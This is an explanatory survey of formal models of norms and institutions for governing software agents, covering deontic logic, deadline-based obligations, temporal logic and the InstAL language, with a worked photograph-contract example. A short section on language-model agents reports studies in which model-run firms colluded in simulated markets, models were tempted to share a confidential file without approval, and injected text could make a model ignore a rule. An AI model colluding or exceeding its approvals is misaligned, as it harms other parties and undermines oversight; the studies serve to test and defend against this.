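# Formal models of norms and institutions for governing autonomous software agents

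## What norms and institutions are for software agents

In computer science, norms and institutions are ways to govern programs from the outside. A norm is a rule stating what a program ought or ought not to do. An institution is an explicit set of rules that imposes norms and defines what actions mean socially, such as whether a message counts as a bid or a promise. Researchers borrowed both ideas from law, philosophy and economics, and since the 1990s have written them in forms that a machine can read, check and enforce. Most of this work belongs to the study of multi-agent systems, in which several programs act in a shared environment. In 2026, researchers began applying some of it to agents that run on large language models.

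### Agents and open systems

An autonomous agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals, usually on someone's behalf. King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, a doctoral thesis from Delft University of Technology, emphasizes that other parties cannot control the agent directly. An agent needs neither feelings nor much intelligence, so a program that decides when a phone's microphone is on qualifies. Suppose a project measures the noise around people's phones to find crowds. It needs the microphones on, but each phone's agent may serve its owner better by switching the microphone off to save battery.

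In an open system, no single team writes all the agents, so nobody can program them all to cooperate. D'Inverno, Luck and colleagues explain in *Communicating Open Systems* that different people write the agents, using different languages and designs, to represent different parties. Agents may enter and leave at any time. Artikis, Sergot and Pitt add in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies* that the agents' internal workings are not public, that the agents need not agree on what would be good for the system as a whole, and that nobody can predict their behaviour.

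Some agents will therefore break the rules, by mistake or on purpose. Outsiders can judge agents only by what they visibly do, so a rule is worth writing only if outsiders can check whether agents followed it. They can check that an agent answered a message before noon, but not that it meant well.

### Why the rules sit outside the agents

In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) used mobile robots to compare ways of coordinating agents. A project at Stanford planned to fill a building with about a hundred robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. A single programmer could be in charge of them all, but would have to foresee every way two robots might get in each other's way and revise the programs whenever a robot came or went. Alternatively, everyone could program freely and resolve conflicts as they arose, but then a central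 arbiter may be overwhelmed with requests, or the robots may have to negotiate at every step.

Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a law that everyone adopts in advance, such as keeping to the right of the path. If every robot obeys, the law prevents head-on collisions without an arbiter or negotiation, and each programmer can still choose their robot's route.

Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that the theory assumes obedience, and that where each agent has a different designer, some laws may look irrational to the agents that are supposed to follow them. In an open system, therefore, somebody has to notice when an agent breaks a rule, and the violation has to have consequences. King calls this top-down governance and contrasts it with bottom-up control, in which the designer programs good behaviour into the agents themselves. A programmer can combine the two by building an agent that takes account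 of whatever regulations it encounters, including ones that nobody knew of when the agent was made.

### What a norm is, and what it is not

A norm states what an agent ought or ought not to do, and the agent may be able to break it. Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, use the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright's list of what a complete norm specifies: the agent it applies to, the action, the circumstances in which it applies, and whether the action is obligatory, forbidden or permitted. Turning those parts into code takes care, particularly with time limits.

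Goals and norms both affect what an agent does next, but a goal belongs to the agent or its owner. If a delivery program fails to meet its goal of finishing its round by noon, its owner may be annoyed, but nobody else has grounds for complaint. A ban on driving through the park comes from other people and applies whatever the program is trying to achieve, though the program may still break it. According to Andrighetto and colleagues, an agent decides based on its own motives and its relation to the society around it, and it will violate a norm if the consequences matter less to it than something else does.

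A program constraint leaves the agent nothing to decide, so a robot whose motor cannot exceed walking pace is not obeying a speed limit. Andrighetto and colleagues regard the possibility of violation as part of what makes something a norm. One of their reasons is that a specification that rules out illegal behaviour does not cover what should happen when such behaviour occurs anyway, as it often does. Even the barrier at a metro station, a common example of a rule that nobody can break, does not stop a passenger determined enough to smash it.

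Designers use both barriers and penalties. Regimentation means building a system so that a forbidden action cannot take effect, as when a station gate opens only for a valid ticket. Enforcement by sanction means allowing violations to occur but detecting and penalising them, as when an inspector on the train fines passengers without tickets.

Andrighetto and colleagues distinguish habits from norms. They imagine an individual alone in an environment, whose surroundings push it into regular patterns of behaviour. They argue that these patterns are habits, because a norm regulates dealings between an individual and others. Someone who takes the same street to work every day breaks no norm by taking a different one.

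People also use "norm" for what is normal in a group, and such regularities can become expectations without anyone having laid them down. Social scientists distinguish r-norms, which come from an authority entitled to speak for the group, from s-norms, which grow out of shared beliefs about how to handle a situation. Formal models of institutions mostly start from r-norms because a computer needs a written rule to work on.

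### Institutions and Searle's two kinds of rule

An institution is an explicit set of rules, outside the agents, that gives events a social meaning and imposes norms. D'Inverno and colleagues follow the economist Douglass North, who used the word for the rules of the game in a society. In this sense, a bank's institution is its rules about deposits and withdrawals, not the building and staff that the everyday word suggests. An institution can be as small as a contract between two agents.

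An institution usually serves somebody's goal, such as fewer collisions, but the goal alone does not determine which side of the path to take. Unlike a constraint in an agent's code, an institution applies to agents that arrive later without anyone changing their programs. It can also be in force before anyone has acted on it, unlike a habit. Nor does it depend on the agents' memories. As d'Inverno and colleagues point out, an action keeps its consequences within the institution even when the agent that performed it has no record of it.

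The philosopher John Searle divided the rules that make up institutions into two kinds, and nearly all the formal work builds on that division. Regulative rules govern things people would do anyway, as table manners govern eating. Constitutive rules create the thing they are about and have the form "A counts as B in context C". The usual example is that a piece of paper with certain printed marks counts as money in the European Union. Without the rule, the paper would still exist but would not be money. Searle calls the paper's existence a brute fact and its status as money an institutional fact.

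Software agents depend heavily on constitutive rules because they exchange only data, and a string of data counts as a bid or a signature only under a rule that makes it one. D'Inverno and colleagues give the example of correspondence chess. Players have sent moves by post, email and even homing pigeon, and the move is the same each time because the rules of chess do not depend on how it is sent. *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (2026) deals with AI agents that share a store of documents. There, a constitutive rule might provide that a passage counts as validated knowledge once it has passed review, while a regulative rule restricts which agents are notified about it.

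Philosophers still argue about how sharp the division between regulative and constitutive rules is. The rules of chess, for example, also regulate moving wooden pieces around a board, which people could do without the rules. Designers of institutions don't have to settle the dispute, because they need both kinds of rule and use them together. *A Framework for Institutions Governing Institutions* (King, Li and colleagues, 2015) defines an institution as a set of regulative and constitutive rules that govern a system. Under one constitutive rule in the paper, killing someone when there is no war counts as murder. A prohibition can then refer to murder instead of listing every act and circumstance it covers.

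### From social laws to language models

The social laws of the early 1990s relied on programmers to obey them. Around the turn of the century, electronic institutions put the rules into software that stood between the agents. A standard example was the Spanish fish market, an auction house with strict conditions on who may trade and how. A program called AMELI enforced the rules of such institutions however the agents worked internally. Meanwhile, other researchers studied how to represent norms, how agents might reason about them, and what should follow a violation. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2005) introduced a symposium on the subject. Participants in further seminars at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in 2007, 2009 and 2012 tried to agree on common definitions, with only partial success. By 2015 a workshop series had formed around what *Coordination,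 Organizations, Institutions and Norms in Multiagent Systems* (Noriega and Sensoy, 2015) described as bringing governance to open systems. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) describes a "modern revival" in which researchers apply the same ideas to agents that run on large language models.

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that training and instructions cannot guarantee that a language model will behave well. A model may acquire goals that its developers did not intend, and agents that behave well individually may collude when they interact. The researchers therefore propose explicit norms outside the model, with monitoring and sanctions.

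A companion paper by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), also titled *Institutional AI*, tested the proposal in simulated markets where pairs of language-model firms decided how much to produce. Under public rules with penalties, the share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50% to 5.6%. A written ban in the models' instructions brought no reliable improvement.

That is good evidence for outside rules in markets like this, but it does not show that instructions are useless in general. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) gave models a confidential file and tempted them to share it with an outside specialist without the required approval. With a detailed written rule, there were no violations in 384 runs, matching the best automatic guard. A brief version of the rule resulted in 27 violations.

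The model in that experiment had little to gain by skipping approval. It earned 10 points for sending the file without permission and 9 for asking first, and a run lasted at most six actions. In the simulated markets, collusion could be profitable round after round. Incentives are the most obvious explanation for the difference in results, but they may not account for all of it, since the tasks and models also differed.

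### A contract for photographs of weather damage

A small example from King and colleagues combines most of these ideas. A requestor wants photographs of weather damage from across a wide area, on demand and over a period of time. It has no cameras there, so it uses crowdsensing, which means collecting data through the devices and time of many volunteers or paid helpers. A provider with a phone might supply the pictures or might lose interest after the first day, so the requestor offers a contract.

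The contract is an institution containing two obligations. When the requestor asks where the provider is, the provider must disclose its location before it leaves the area. When the requestor asks for a photograph, the provider must supply one before it leaves its current place. Suppose the provider receives a message while in street A. A constitutive rule could make that message count as a request for a photograph, which brings the second obligation into force. The provider can still leave street A without sending the photograph, but it then violates the norm, and the contract may specify a punishment. The provider's own goals, such as receiving payment for little effort, may well explain the violation, but they do not affect whether it occurred.

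The provider is sometimes in places that it wants to keep private, such as a clinic. The contract as drafted makes no exception for these places, so a request that arrives at the wrong moment would oblige the provider to reveal its location. The provider has therefore written a service policy stating that no contract may oblige it to disclose its location while it is in a sensitive place, or to supply a photograph before it has accepted the request. The policy is also an institution, but it governs the contract rather than the provider's behaviour. The provider rejects any contract that does not comply.

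King and colleagues deliberately kept the case simple. They assume, for example, that a trusted third party can confirm that a place is sensitive without revealing which place it is, though arranging this would be a serious engineering problem. The setting was less artificial, because King's research was part of SHINE, a Delft project that aimed to gather environmental data from sensors that other people already owned, from phones to weather radars. King expected phone owners to receive many such contracts as new needs for data arose, and wanted software to accept or reject them according to each owner's policy.

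## How a norm is written so that a machine can check it

The obligations in the photograph contract are still written in English, and an ordinary program cannot check an English sentence against a log of events. Somebody has to rewrite them in a notation that defines what counts as keeping or breaking a norm. Philosophers devised notations for obligation long before software agents existed. The best known one cannot properly handle duties that arise after somebody has broken a norm, which is a serious defect if the contract has a penalty clause.

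### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Von Wright published the first workable system in 1951, and logicians call a later form of it standard deontic logic. It adds three operators to ordinary logic. If p stands for "the provider sends a photograph", then Op means that p is obligatory, Pp that p is permitted and Fp that p is forbidden. One operator is enough to define the other two. Something is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory (Fp = O¬p, where ¬ means "not"), and permitted if its opposite is not obligatory (Pp = ¬O¬p).

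Logicians interpret the operators using possible worlds. In some of these worlds, called ideal, everyone does what they ought to do in ours. Op is true if p is true in every ideal world, and Pp is true if p is true in at least one. The actual world need not be ideal, so obligations can be violated. For example, it can be true that the provider ought to send a photograph even though it never sends one.

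One axiom of the system is Op → Pp, or "whatever is obligatory is permitted". In terms of worlds, it means there is always at least one ideal world. Op and O¬p can therefore never both be true, because p would have to be both true and false in that world.

### Chisholm's puzzle

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm found four statements that cause trouble for this logic. They concern a man called Jones, whose neighbours need help:

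1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

In English the four statements are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. A good formal version should preserve both features.

Let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells his neighbours". Statement 1 becomes Og, so Jones goes in every ideal world. Statement 2 becomes O(g → t), so in every ideal world where he goes, he also tells his neighbours. Since he goes in every ideal world, he tells his neighbours in every ideal world, which gives Ot. Statement 3 becomes ¬g → O¬t, and statement 4 is ¬g. Together they give O¬t. Jones therefore ought to tell his neighbours and ought not to tell them, which the axiom rules out.

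Rewriting statement 2 as g → Ot removes the contradiction, because Jones doesn't go and Ot no longer follows. But classical logic counts any if-then statement with a false condition as true, so statement 2 now follows from statement 4, as would any other obligation conditional on his going. Statement 3 can also be rewritten, as O(¬g → ¬t), but then it follows from statement 1, because Jones goes in every ideal world and the condition ¬g is false in all of them. Every combination of these forms produces either a contradiction or a redundant statement.

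Statement 3 is a contrary-to-duty norm, which applies when somebody has failed in another duty. Nobody fails in a duty in an ideal world, so we can't work out from ideal worlds what somebody should do after a failure. King points out that the law commonly uses such norms to define punishments. For example, you should not speed, but if you do, you should pay a fine. Some logicians rank worlds from better to worse, so that the speeder pays the fine in the best of the worlds where somebody speeds. Others treat the broken duty as one that held only at first sight and gives way to the secondary duty. Neither approach by itself deals with time, and standard deontic logic cannot express that one thing must happen before another.

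### An aim and a deadline

King and colleagues use a much plainer form. They write an obligation as obl(a, d) and a prohibition as pro(a, d), where a is the aim and d the deadline. Each is an event or a fluent, which is a statement whose truth can change over time, such as "the provider is in street A". (Either can also be another norm, which lets one institution regulate another.) The obligation to supply a photograph becomes:

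`obl(provide_photo(street_a, provider, requestor), leave(street_a, provider))`

A formula that merges the aim with the deadline is harder to check. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) uses a language model to turn university policies into deontic logic and then into automatic checks on records. "Students must register before classes begin" becomes O(RegisterBefore(x, Classes)) for every student x, so the deadline is just part of a name. The resulting check reports a failure whenever a student's record has no RegisterBefore entry, so a student with weeks left to register gets the same result as one who has missed the deadline.

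Under obl and pro, once an event brings a norm into force, the norm stays in force until it is discharged or violated. An obligation is discharged if the aim comes about strictly before the deadline, and violated if the deadline comes first. A prohibition is discharged if the deadline comes first, and violated if the aim comes about before the deadline or at the same moment. The table applies these definitions to three short traces, or sequences of events. For comparison, it includes a prohibition on supplying the photograph before leaving the street.

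| Trace | Obligation | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, then leaving | Discharge at the photograph | Violation at the photograph |
| Leaving, then photograph | Violation on leaving | Discharge on leaving |
| Photograph and leaving at the same moment | No discharge | Violation |

If the provider takes the photograph first, the obligation ends and leaving the street has no further effect. If the provider leaves first, that is a violation, and a late photograph does not undo it. King and colleagues ran a version of this case in which the provider receives a request in street A and then enters street B. A constitutive rule makes entering one street count as leaving the other, and the program reports a violation.

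The outcome is less clear when the aim and the deadline occur at the same time. King and colleagues' program allows only one outside event at each step, so a tie requires a single event that counts as two. Suppose the provider sends a sign-off message from the street with the photograph attached, and the rules count it as both supplying the photograph and leaving. The prohibition is violated. The obligation is not discharged, because the aim did not come strictly before the deadline, but the deadline did not come before the aim either.

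To save space, the paper prints the program's rule for discharging an obligation but omits the one for violating it. If the omitted rule tests only whether the deadline has arrived, which seems the natural reading, an aim reached exactly at the deadline counts as a violation. If the rule also requires the aim to be absent, an obligation whose aim is reached at the deadline stays in force afterwards. King's thesis describes a logic by Broersen and colleagues that instead counts this as fulfilment. Treating it as a violation or as fulfilment is workable, but a designer has to choose one, because two monitors with different conventions would classify the same trace differently.

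This form also avoids much of Chisholm's difficulty. A violation is an event that removes the broken norm and can bring another into force. In an example King discusses, there must be no fence, but any fence must be white. Once somebody puts up a fence, the prohibition is violated and ends, and an obligation to paint the fence white can begin. The two norms are never in force together, so they cannot contradict.

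Jones's case is harder because he must decide whether to tell his neighbours before anyone can establish that he has failed to go. The designer would need an earlier event to trigger the second duty, such as Jones deciding to stay at home.

This simplicity has drawbacks. There is no operator for permission, because King and colleagues treat anything not prohibited as permitted. The deadline may also never arrive, so a provider who stays in street A indefinitely without sending a photograph never violates the obligation.

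### Formulas over whole traces

Linear temporal logic describes how the truth of statements changes along a trace. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, use three of its operators. G a means that a is true from now on, F a means that a is true at some point, and a U b means that a stays true until b becomes true. With "!" for "not", the photograph norm could be:

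`G(request -> (!leave U photo))`

The formula means that whenever a request arrives, the provider does not leave until it has supplied a photograph. This is close to the obligation in the contract but differs in two ways. First, the formula is true even if the provider supplies the photograph and leaves at the same moment. Replacing `photo` with `photo & !leave` would exclude that case. Second, the formula requires the photograph to arrive eventually, so it is false if the provider waits in the street forever without supplying one. A designer who wants to allow this can add the alternative "or the provider never leaves".

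Temporal logic lets designers combine conditions freely and spell out choices that obl(a, d) leaves to its definitions. They can also use existing software to check whether a system satisfies a formula. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes linear temporal logic and its variants as the main specification language for the plans of AI agents. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) describes how Maierhofer and colleagues formalised German interstate traffic rules in metric temporal logic, a variant that measures time. They extracted the rules, made them concrete, defined the terms and then wrote the formulas.

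But a temporal formula is only true or false of a trace, and nothing in the notation marks it as a norm. "The provider does not leave" could describe a prohibition or a locked gate. A designer who wants a violation to trigger a fine has to add a separate statement that a violation has occurred. Permission is also hard to express, because a trace in which nobody uses a permission looks the same as one in which no permission existed. Some researchers, including Broersen and colleagues, therefore combine temporal and deontic operators. These logics are more expressive, but designers have to learn two sets of operators.

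### Deadlines on a clock

"Before leaving the street" ties the deadline to an event, but many obligations have a deadline in hours or days. *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines* (Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, 2013) represents these as triples of a condition, an aim and a time allowed. Its example is (pay, receipt, 1): if the buyer has paid, the seller must send a receipt within one day. Without a time limit, the seller could always claim to be about to send the receipt, and nobody could establish a violation. For the same reason, the model requires time to keep advancing past any given point. The provider who waits indefinitely in street A would eventually violate a norm of this kind.

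Norms with timed deadlines raise a problem that Hindriks and van Riemsdijk call deadline shifting. Suppose that when an alarm rings, everyone must leave the building within ten minutes. The norm's condition remains true while the alarm keeps ringing. If each moment of ringing created a new obligation, the deadline would keep moving and people could stay inside for as long as the alarm rang. But if somebody announced over a loudspeaker that everyone must leave within ten minutes, and repeated the announcement two minutes later, people could reasonably think the deadline had been extended by two minutes.

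Times alone can't distinguish these cases, so the designer has to specify which is which. The model includes a blocking relation, under which an earlier application of a norm prevents later ones, and a cancelling relation, under which a later application replaces an earlier one. The alarm norm blocks itself, while the loudspeaker norm cancels itself. Either relation can also hold between different norms, for example when an obligation to prepare a lecture cancels an obligation to finish a paper.

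The designer also lists the norms whose obligations end at the deadline. An obligation to deliver a wedding cake is pointless after the wedding, but a debt remains after the payment date. Under obl(a, d) every violated obligation ends, so a debt would need a second norm requiring late payment. But Hindriks and van Riemsdijk deal only with obligations to achieve something, so their triples cannot replace pro(a, d).

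### Duties to somebody

In obl(a, d), the requestor appears only as a detail of the aim, so the form does not identify the requestor as the party with grounds for complaint if the photograph never arrives. The language eFLINT makes such relationships explicit. It draws on the legal theory of Wesley Hohfeld, as van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2025) explain in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*. Every duty has a holder, who must act, and a claimant, who benefits. Every power has a performer, who can change the legal situation by acting, and a recipient, whose position changes. For instance, a person who signs a purchase agreement creates an obligation to pay.

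Designers can therefore distinguish between what someone can physically do, what they are permitted to do and what they have the power to do. An employee whose manager has forbidden them to sign contracts, for example, might still have the power to bind the company by signing one. In the photograph contract, the provider would owe the requestor a duty, which the requestor would have the power to create by sending a request.

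By 2025 eleven software systems used eFLINT, including one service in regular operation that an industrial partner maintains. This shows that the language can be applied to varied problems, but not that it is easier to use than its rivals. Its designers intend it for software experts and expect lawyers to write in a companion language, FLINT. Its semantics do not yet cover clocks, so a ten-minute limit would need an outside event to signal that the time is up.

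### Norms in ordinary language

If an agent runs on a language model, its developer can write the norm in English, putting "send the photograph before you leave the street" in the prompt, the text the model receives as instructions. Anyone who can write can add or change such a norm, and the model can apply common sense to details that nobody defined, such as whether a blurred picture will do. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, consider the flexibility of natural language a great advantage for communication between agents, but warn that it brings back the misunderstandings formal languages were supposed to prevent.

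The sentence leaves open what would count as a violation, whether or not the model obeys it. It does not settle the tie, and two observers could disagree about whether stepping into a doorway counts as leaving. A solver also cannot use the sentence to search for every trace that would break the norm, as it can with obl(a, d). Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) argue in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* that text an attacker slips into a model's input may cause the model to ignore a rule, but cannot do the same to a separate program that checks each action against formal rules.

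The obstacle is the labour of writing formal rules. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) cites anecdotal evidence that an experienced coder can formalise only four or five pages of law a day. Mondl and colleagues worked with an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues had a language model translate the policy into Cedar, a language for access rules. A program then checked the result for errors and contradictions, and another model judged whether it matched the original. Their version covered more of the policy than the hand-coded one. But Cedar keeps no record of past events, so it is poorly suited to norms about the order of actions, such as the one about the photograph.

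### How accurately language models translate rules

Newcomb and Ochoa tested whether language models could translate written requirements into linear temporal logic. They chose 15 requirements from real software documents and gave them to six models, with two worked examples in the prompt. Each model translated each requirement five times in separate sessions, producing 450 formulas. The researchers checked each formula by hand and accepted any that was logically equivalent to a correct answer.

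On a single attempt, accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. With five attempts, each model produced at least one correct formula for 87% to 93% of the requirements. The five-attempt results are less useful in practice because someone who understands temporal logic still has to pick out the correct formula.

Long requirements were not necessarily hard. All the models succeeded every time on a long one that described repeated attempts to set up a call until one of several things happened, since its structure matched the "until" operator. They did worst on a short requirement that allowed manual override except under two special conditions, where only 17% of attempts were correct. In a typical wrong answer, the formula meant "if neither condition holds, override is permitted". That formula is still true when one of the conditions holds and override is permitted anyway, which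 is the case the requirement was meant to exclude.

The second-worst result, 27%, was for a rule that only the person who started a call may talk, while others may only listen. Many formulas covered only the speaker or only the listeners. Both requirements concern who may do what, and temporal logic has no operators for permission or for the parties to a rule, so the choice of notation may explain part of the failure. The test was also small, and newer models may well do better than the six tested, which all date from 2025.

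Exceptions cause errors in other notations too. *From Statute to Control Flow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could map the ways clauses of laws and policies modify one another. The models usually quoted the relevant passages but often attached an exception to the wrong rule. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.2 scored 0.22 for connecting clauses correctly where there were no exceptions, and 0.07 where exceptions had exceptions of their own.

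Unfamiliar wording also causes errors. Kaewsawee and colleagues' system correctly classified 86.9% of the university rules as obligations, permissions or prohibitions, but it missed nearly all the permissions in lease contracts. The instructions treated "shall" as a sign of obligation, whereas leases often grant permission with the words "shall be entitled".

A perfect score is hard to define because experts also disagree about how to formalise a text. Horner and colleagues tested models on an Australian consumer code for telecommunications. The models labelled every obligation, permission and prohibition correctly, but even the best set-ups fully reproduced only 69% of the rules that experts had written. Some of the extra rules the models wrote were reasonable readings of the code that the experts had left out. Horner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which three experienced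 coders independently formalised the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act. Only about 3% of their rules matched in meaning, rising to between 26% and 53% after they agreed on a common vocabulary.

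## How an institution turns events into facts and obligations

The obligation to supply a photograph begins when the requestor asks for one and ends when the provider supplies it or leaves the street. A program that monitors the contract therefore has to record what has happened and compute what each new event changes. Most designers build it as a state machine, which consists of a description of the current situation and rules for updating it.

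One of the best-developed versions is InstAL, the Institutional Action Language, from the University of Bath. In *Answer set programming for representing and reasoning about virtual institutions* (2007), Cliffe, De Vos and Padget argued that institutions would be useful only if designers could prove what does or does not hold in every possible encounter between agents, as they can for other safety-critical systems. Owen Cliffe's thesis, *Specifying and Analysing Institutions in Multi-agent Systems* (2007), gives the first full description of the language. King and colleagues adapted InstAL in 2015, and the photograph contract uses their version.

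### The five parts of an institution

King and colleagues define an institution as a tuple, or ordered list, of five parts: ⟨E, F, C, G, Δ⟩.

- E is the set of events. Some are observable, such as a message arriving. Others exist only under the institution's rules, such as a request or the violation of a norm.
- F is the set of fluents. It includes facts about the world, such as "the provider is in street A", and also the norms themselves, written obl(a, d) or pro(a, d).
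- C is the consequence function, which gives the fluents that an event starts and ends.
- G is the event generation function, which gives the events that another event counts as.
- Δ is the initial state.

A state is the set of fluents that are true at a given moment, and any fluent missing from the set is false. The program therefore stores an obligation the same way it stores the provider's location. With 20 fluents there are more than a million possible states, but the designer doesn't have to list them, because C and G produce each state as needed.

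G and C each take an event and a condition on the current state, which King and colleagues write as X. The condition can require some fluents to be true and others to be false. G returns a set of institutional events, while C returns two sets of fluents, one to start and one to end. G contains the constitutive rules. In Searle's formula "A counts as B in context C", A is the incoming event, B is the event that G returns, and the context is the condition X. The function C contains the regulative rules, since the fluents it starts can be norms, but it also contains rules that only update facts.

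### One step of the machine

The program handles one observed event at a time:

1. It applies G to the event. If this produces new events, it applies G to those as well, and continues until nothing new appears.
2. It compares all these events with the norms in force, and adds a discharge or violation event for each norm that has been met or broken.
3. It applies C to every event on the list, which gives the fluents to start and the fluents to end.
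4. It builds the next state by taking the old one, removing the fluents and norms that have ended, and adding those that have started.

Everything else persists, by a convention known as inertia. Without it, the designer would have to list everything that each event leaves unchanged, for example that asking for a photograph doesn't change which street the provider is on. If the institution doesn't recognise an event, the state does not change.

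The program checks every condition against the old state, even for events it generates partway through a step. This matters when the provider changes streets, because the old state still places the provider in the first street.

The order of the first two steps varies between versions. *Normative Design using Inductive Learning* (Corapi, Russo and colleagues, 2011) describes the original InstAL, in which the program checks for violations only after G has finished. King and colleagues put both steps in the same loop, so a violation can count as a further event, such as a breach of the whole contract, before the state changes.

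### The photograph contract, event by event

The contract needs only a few rules. G's one rule about movement is that when the provider enters another street, this counts as leaving the current one. Under C, entering a street starts the fluent that places the provider there, and leaving ends it. A request for a photograph starts the photograph obligation, and a request for the provider's location starts an obligation to disclose it before leaving the current street. Each observed event also counts as an institutional event of the same name.

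King and colleagues ran these rules on three events. The table omits the step from observed events to institutional events of the same name.

| Observed event | Further events in the same step | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial state) | None | Provider in street A |
| Requestor asks for a photograph of street A | None | Provider in street A; photograph obligation |
| Provider enters street B | Provider leaves street A; violation of the photograph obligation | Provider in street B |
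| Requestor asks for the provider's location | None | Provider in street B; location obligation |

In the second event, the phone reports only that the provider has entered street B. The old state places the provider in street A, so the movement rule generates the event of leaving street A. Leaving is the deadline for the photograph obligation, and no photograph has arrived, so the program adds a violation. C then replaces street A with street B in the state, and the broken obligation disappears.

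The contract has no rule about what follows a violation, so the next state does not record one. To impose a penalty, a designer could add a rule to C that creates an obligation to pay when the violation occurs.

The third event creates an obligation that the provider would want to avoid. Street B is on a list of sensitive places, which is part of the state but left out of the table because it never changes. No rule in the contract refers to that list, so the location obligation starts, contrary to the provider's policy on contracts.

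### The same rules as a logic program

To run the contract, King and colleagues translate it into answer set programming. In this form of logic programming, the programmer describes what a solution must look like and a general-purpose solver finds every solution, or "answer set". The three rules below follow King and colleagues' translation, but use the names from the example and leave out some housekeeping conditions. In the rules, `:-` means "if" and a comma between conditions means "and".

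```
occurred(leave(street_a, provider), contract, Now) :-
    occurred(enter(street_b, provider), contract, Now),
    holdsat(at(street_a, provider), contract, Now).

initiated(obl(provide_photo(street_a, provider, requestor),
              leave(street_a, provider)), contract, Now) :-
    occurred(request_photo(street_a, requestor, provider), contract, Now).

holdsat(Fluent, contract, Next) :-
    holdsat(Fluent, contract, Now),
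    not terminated(Fluent, contract, Now),
    next(Now, Next).
```

The first rule comes from G and makes entering street B count as leaving street A. The second comes from C and starts the photograph obligation. The third is the inertia rule, which keeps a fluent that is true now true at the next moment unless something ends it. Here `not` means that the program cannot derive that the fluent ended. The designer therefore needs to write rules only for the events that end a fluent.

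If the designer supplies a complete trace, with an event for every step, there is exactly one answer set, which lists every event and every fluent at each moment. Corapi and colleagues note that the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Designers can use such runs as tests by comparing the answer set with the outcome they expect.

Even one trace can expose a mistake. King and colleagues' printed table of rules swaps the two agents in the photograph rule, so a request would oblige the requestor to take the picture. Their program's output has the agents in the right order. If the program had contained the mistake, the state after the first event would have shown it.

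If the designer sets only the length of the trace, the solver fills in the events and returns one answer set for every possible sequence. With ten possible events, there are 1,000 traces of three events and ten billion traces of ten. Padget, Elakehal and colleagues (2016), in *InstAL*, warn of this exponential growth and advise designers to restrict the search with constraints, which are rules that discard unwanted answer sets. For example, a constraint might discard every trace without a violation. If no answer sets remain, the agents cannot break a norm within that number of steps, though they might in a longer trace.

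This kind of search also covers sequences that the designer would not think to test. As printed, the movement rule does not require the two streets to be different. Suppose that, after the three events in the table, a faulty phone reports again that it has entered street B. The state already places the provider in street B, so on a literal reading the report also counts as leaving street B. The provider then violates the location obligation without having moved. A search over traces of four events would find this case, and one extra condition in the rule would prevent it.

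Cliffe, De Vos and Padget (2008) report a proof that InstAL's translation is sound and complete, so the answer sets correspond exactly to the behaviour of the formal model. The proof rules out errors in the translation, but a rule can still fail to express what its author meant.

Padget and colleagues describe two further uses while agents are running. As a monitor, the program receives one event at a time, computes the next state and passes any new obligations to the agents, which decide whether to comply. Researchers have used InstAL this way to guide computer-controlled characters in the virtual world Second Life. As an oracle, the program can be queried by an agent to check whether a planned action would break a norm. InstAL only keeps the record, and the participants are responsible for responding to violations.

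### Acting without the power to act

The rule that starts the photograph obligation has no condition on who sends the request. If the program's list of agents included an agent outside the contract, that agent's message would bind the provider just as the requestor's does. The contract needs a way to express that only the requestor has the power to make requests.

In the original InstAL, an institutional event e can occur and affect the institution only if the fluent pow(e), for "power", is in the current state. A separate fluent, perm(e), records whether e is permitted. An event without permission still takes effect but also produces a violation.

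Padget and colleagues illustrate both fluents with a call for tenders for a building. When the buyer publishes the call, the rules give each bidder the power and permission to register a bid. A bidder can send a message containing a bid before publication, but the message does not register the bid.

King and colleagues' version has neither fluent, so a designer who wants to limit who can do something has to write the limit into the condition X of every rule it affects.

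InstAL's treatment of power goes back to Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, who published a logic of institutionalised power in 1996. They wrote "A counts as B in institution s" as A ⇒ₛ B, using a new connective instead of the ordinary "if A then B". An ordinary conditional is true whenever A is false, so every gesture that nobody makes would count as a bid. It also doesn't specify the institution, although a raised hand is a bid in an auction room but not in a classroom. Boella and van der Torre, in *A Logical Architecture of a Normative System*, later adapted the proposal and combined it with separate logics for obligations and permissions. In a survey of formal theories of rights and duties, Sergot stresses that legal power cannot be reduced to permission and counts the omission of power among those theories' main shortcomings.

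Power also differs from practical ability. Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, imagine an owner who leaves goods with a broker to sell. They based the case loosely on a real dispute over a Star Wars Lego collection and simplified the law. If the broker goes bankrupt, it loses its power to sell. But the goods and the owner's instruction are still in place, so the broker can hand the goods to a customer and take the money.

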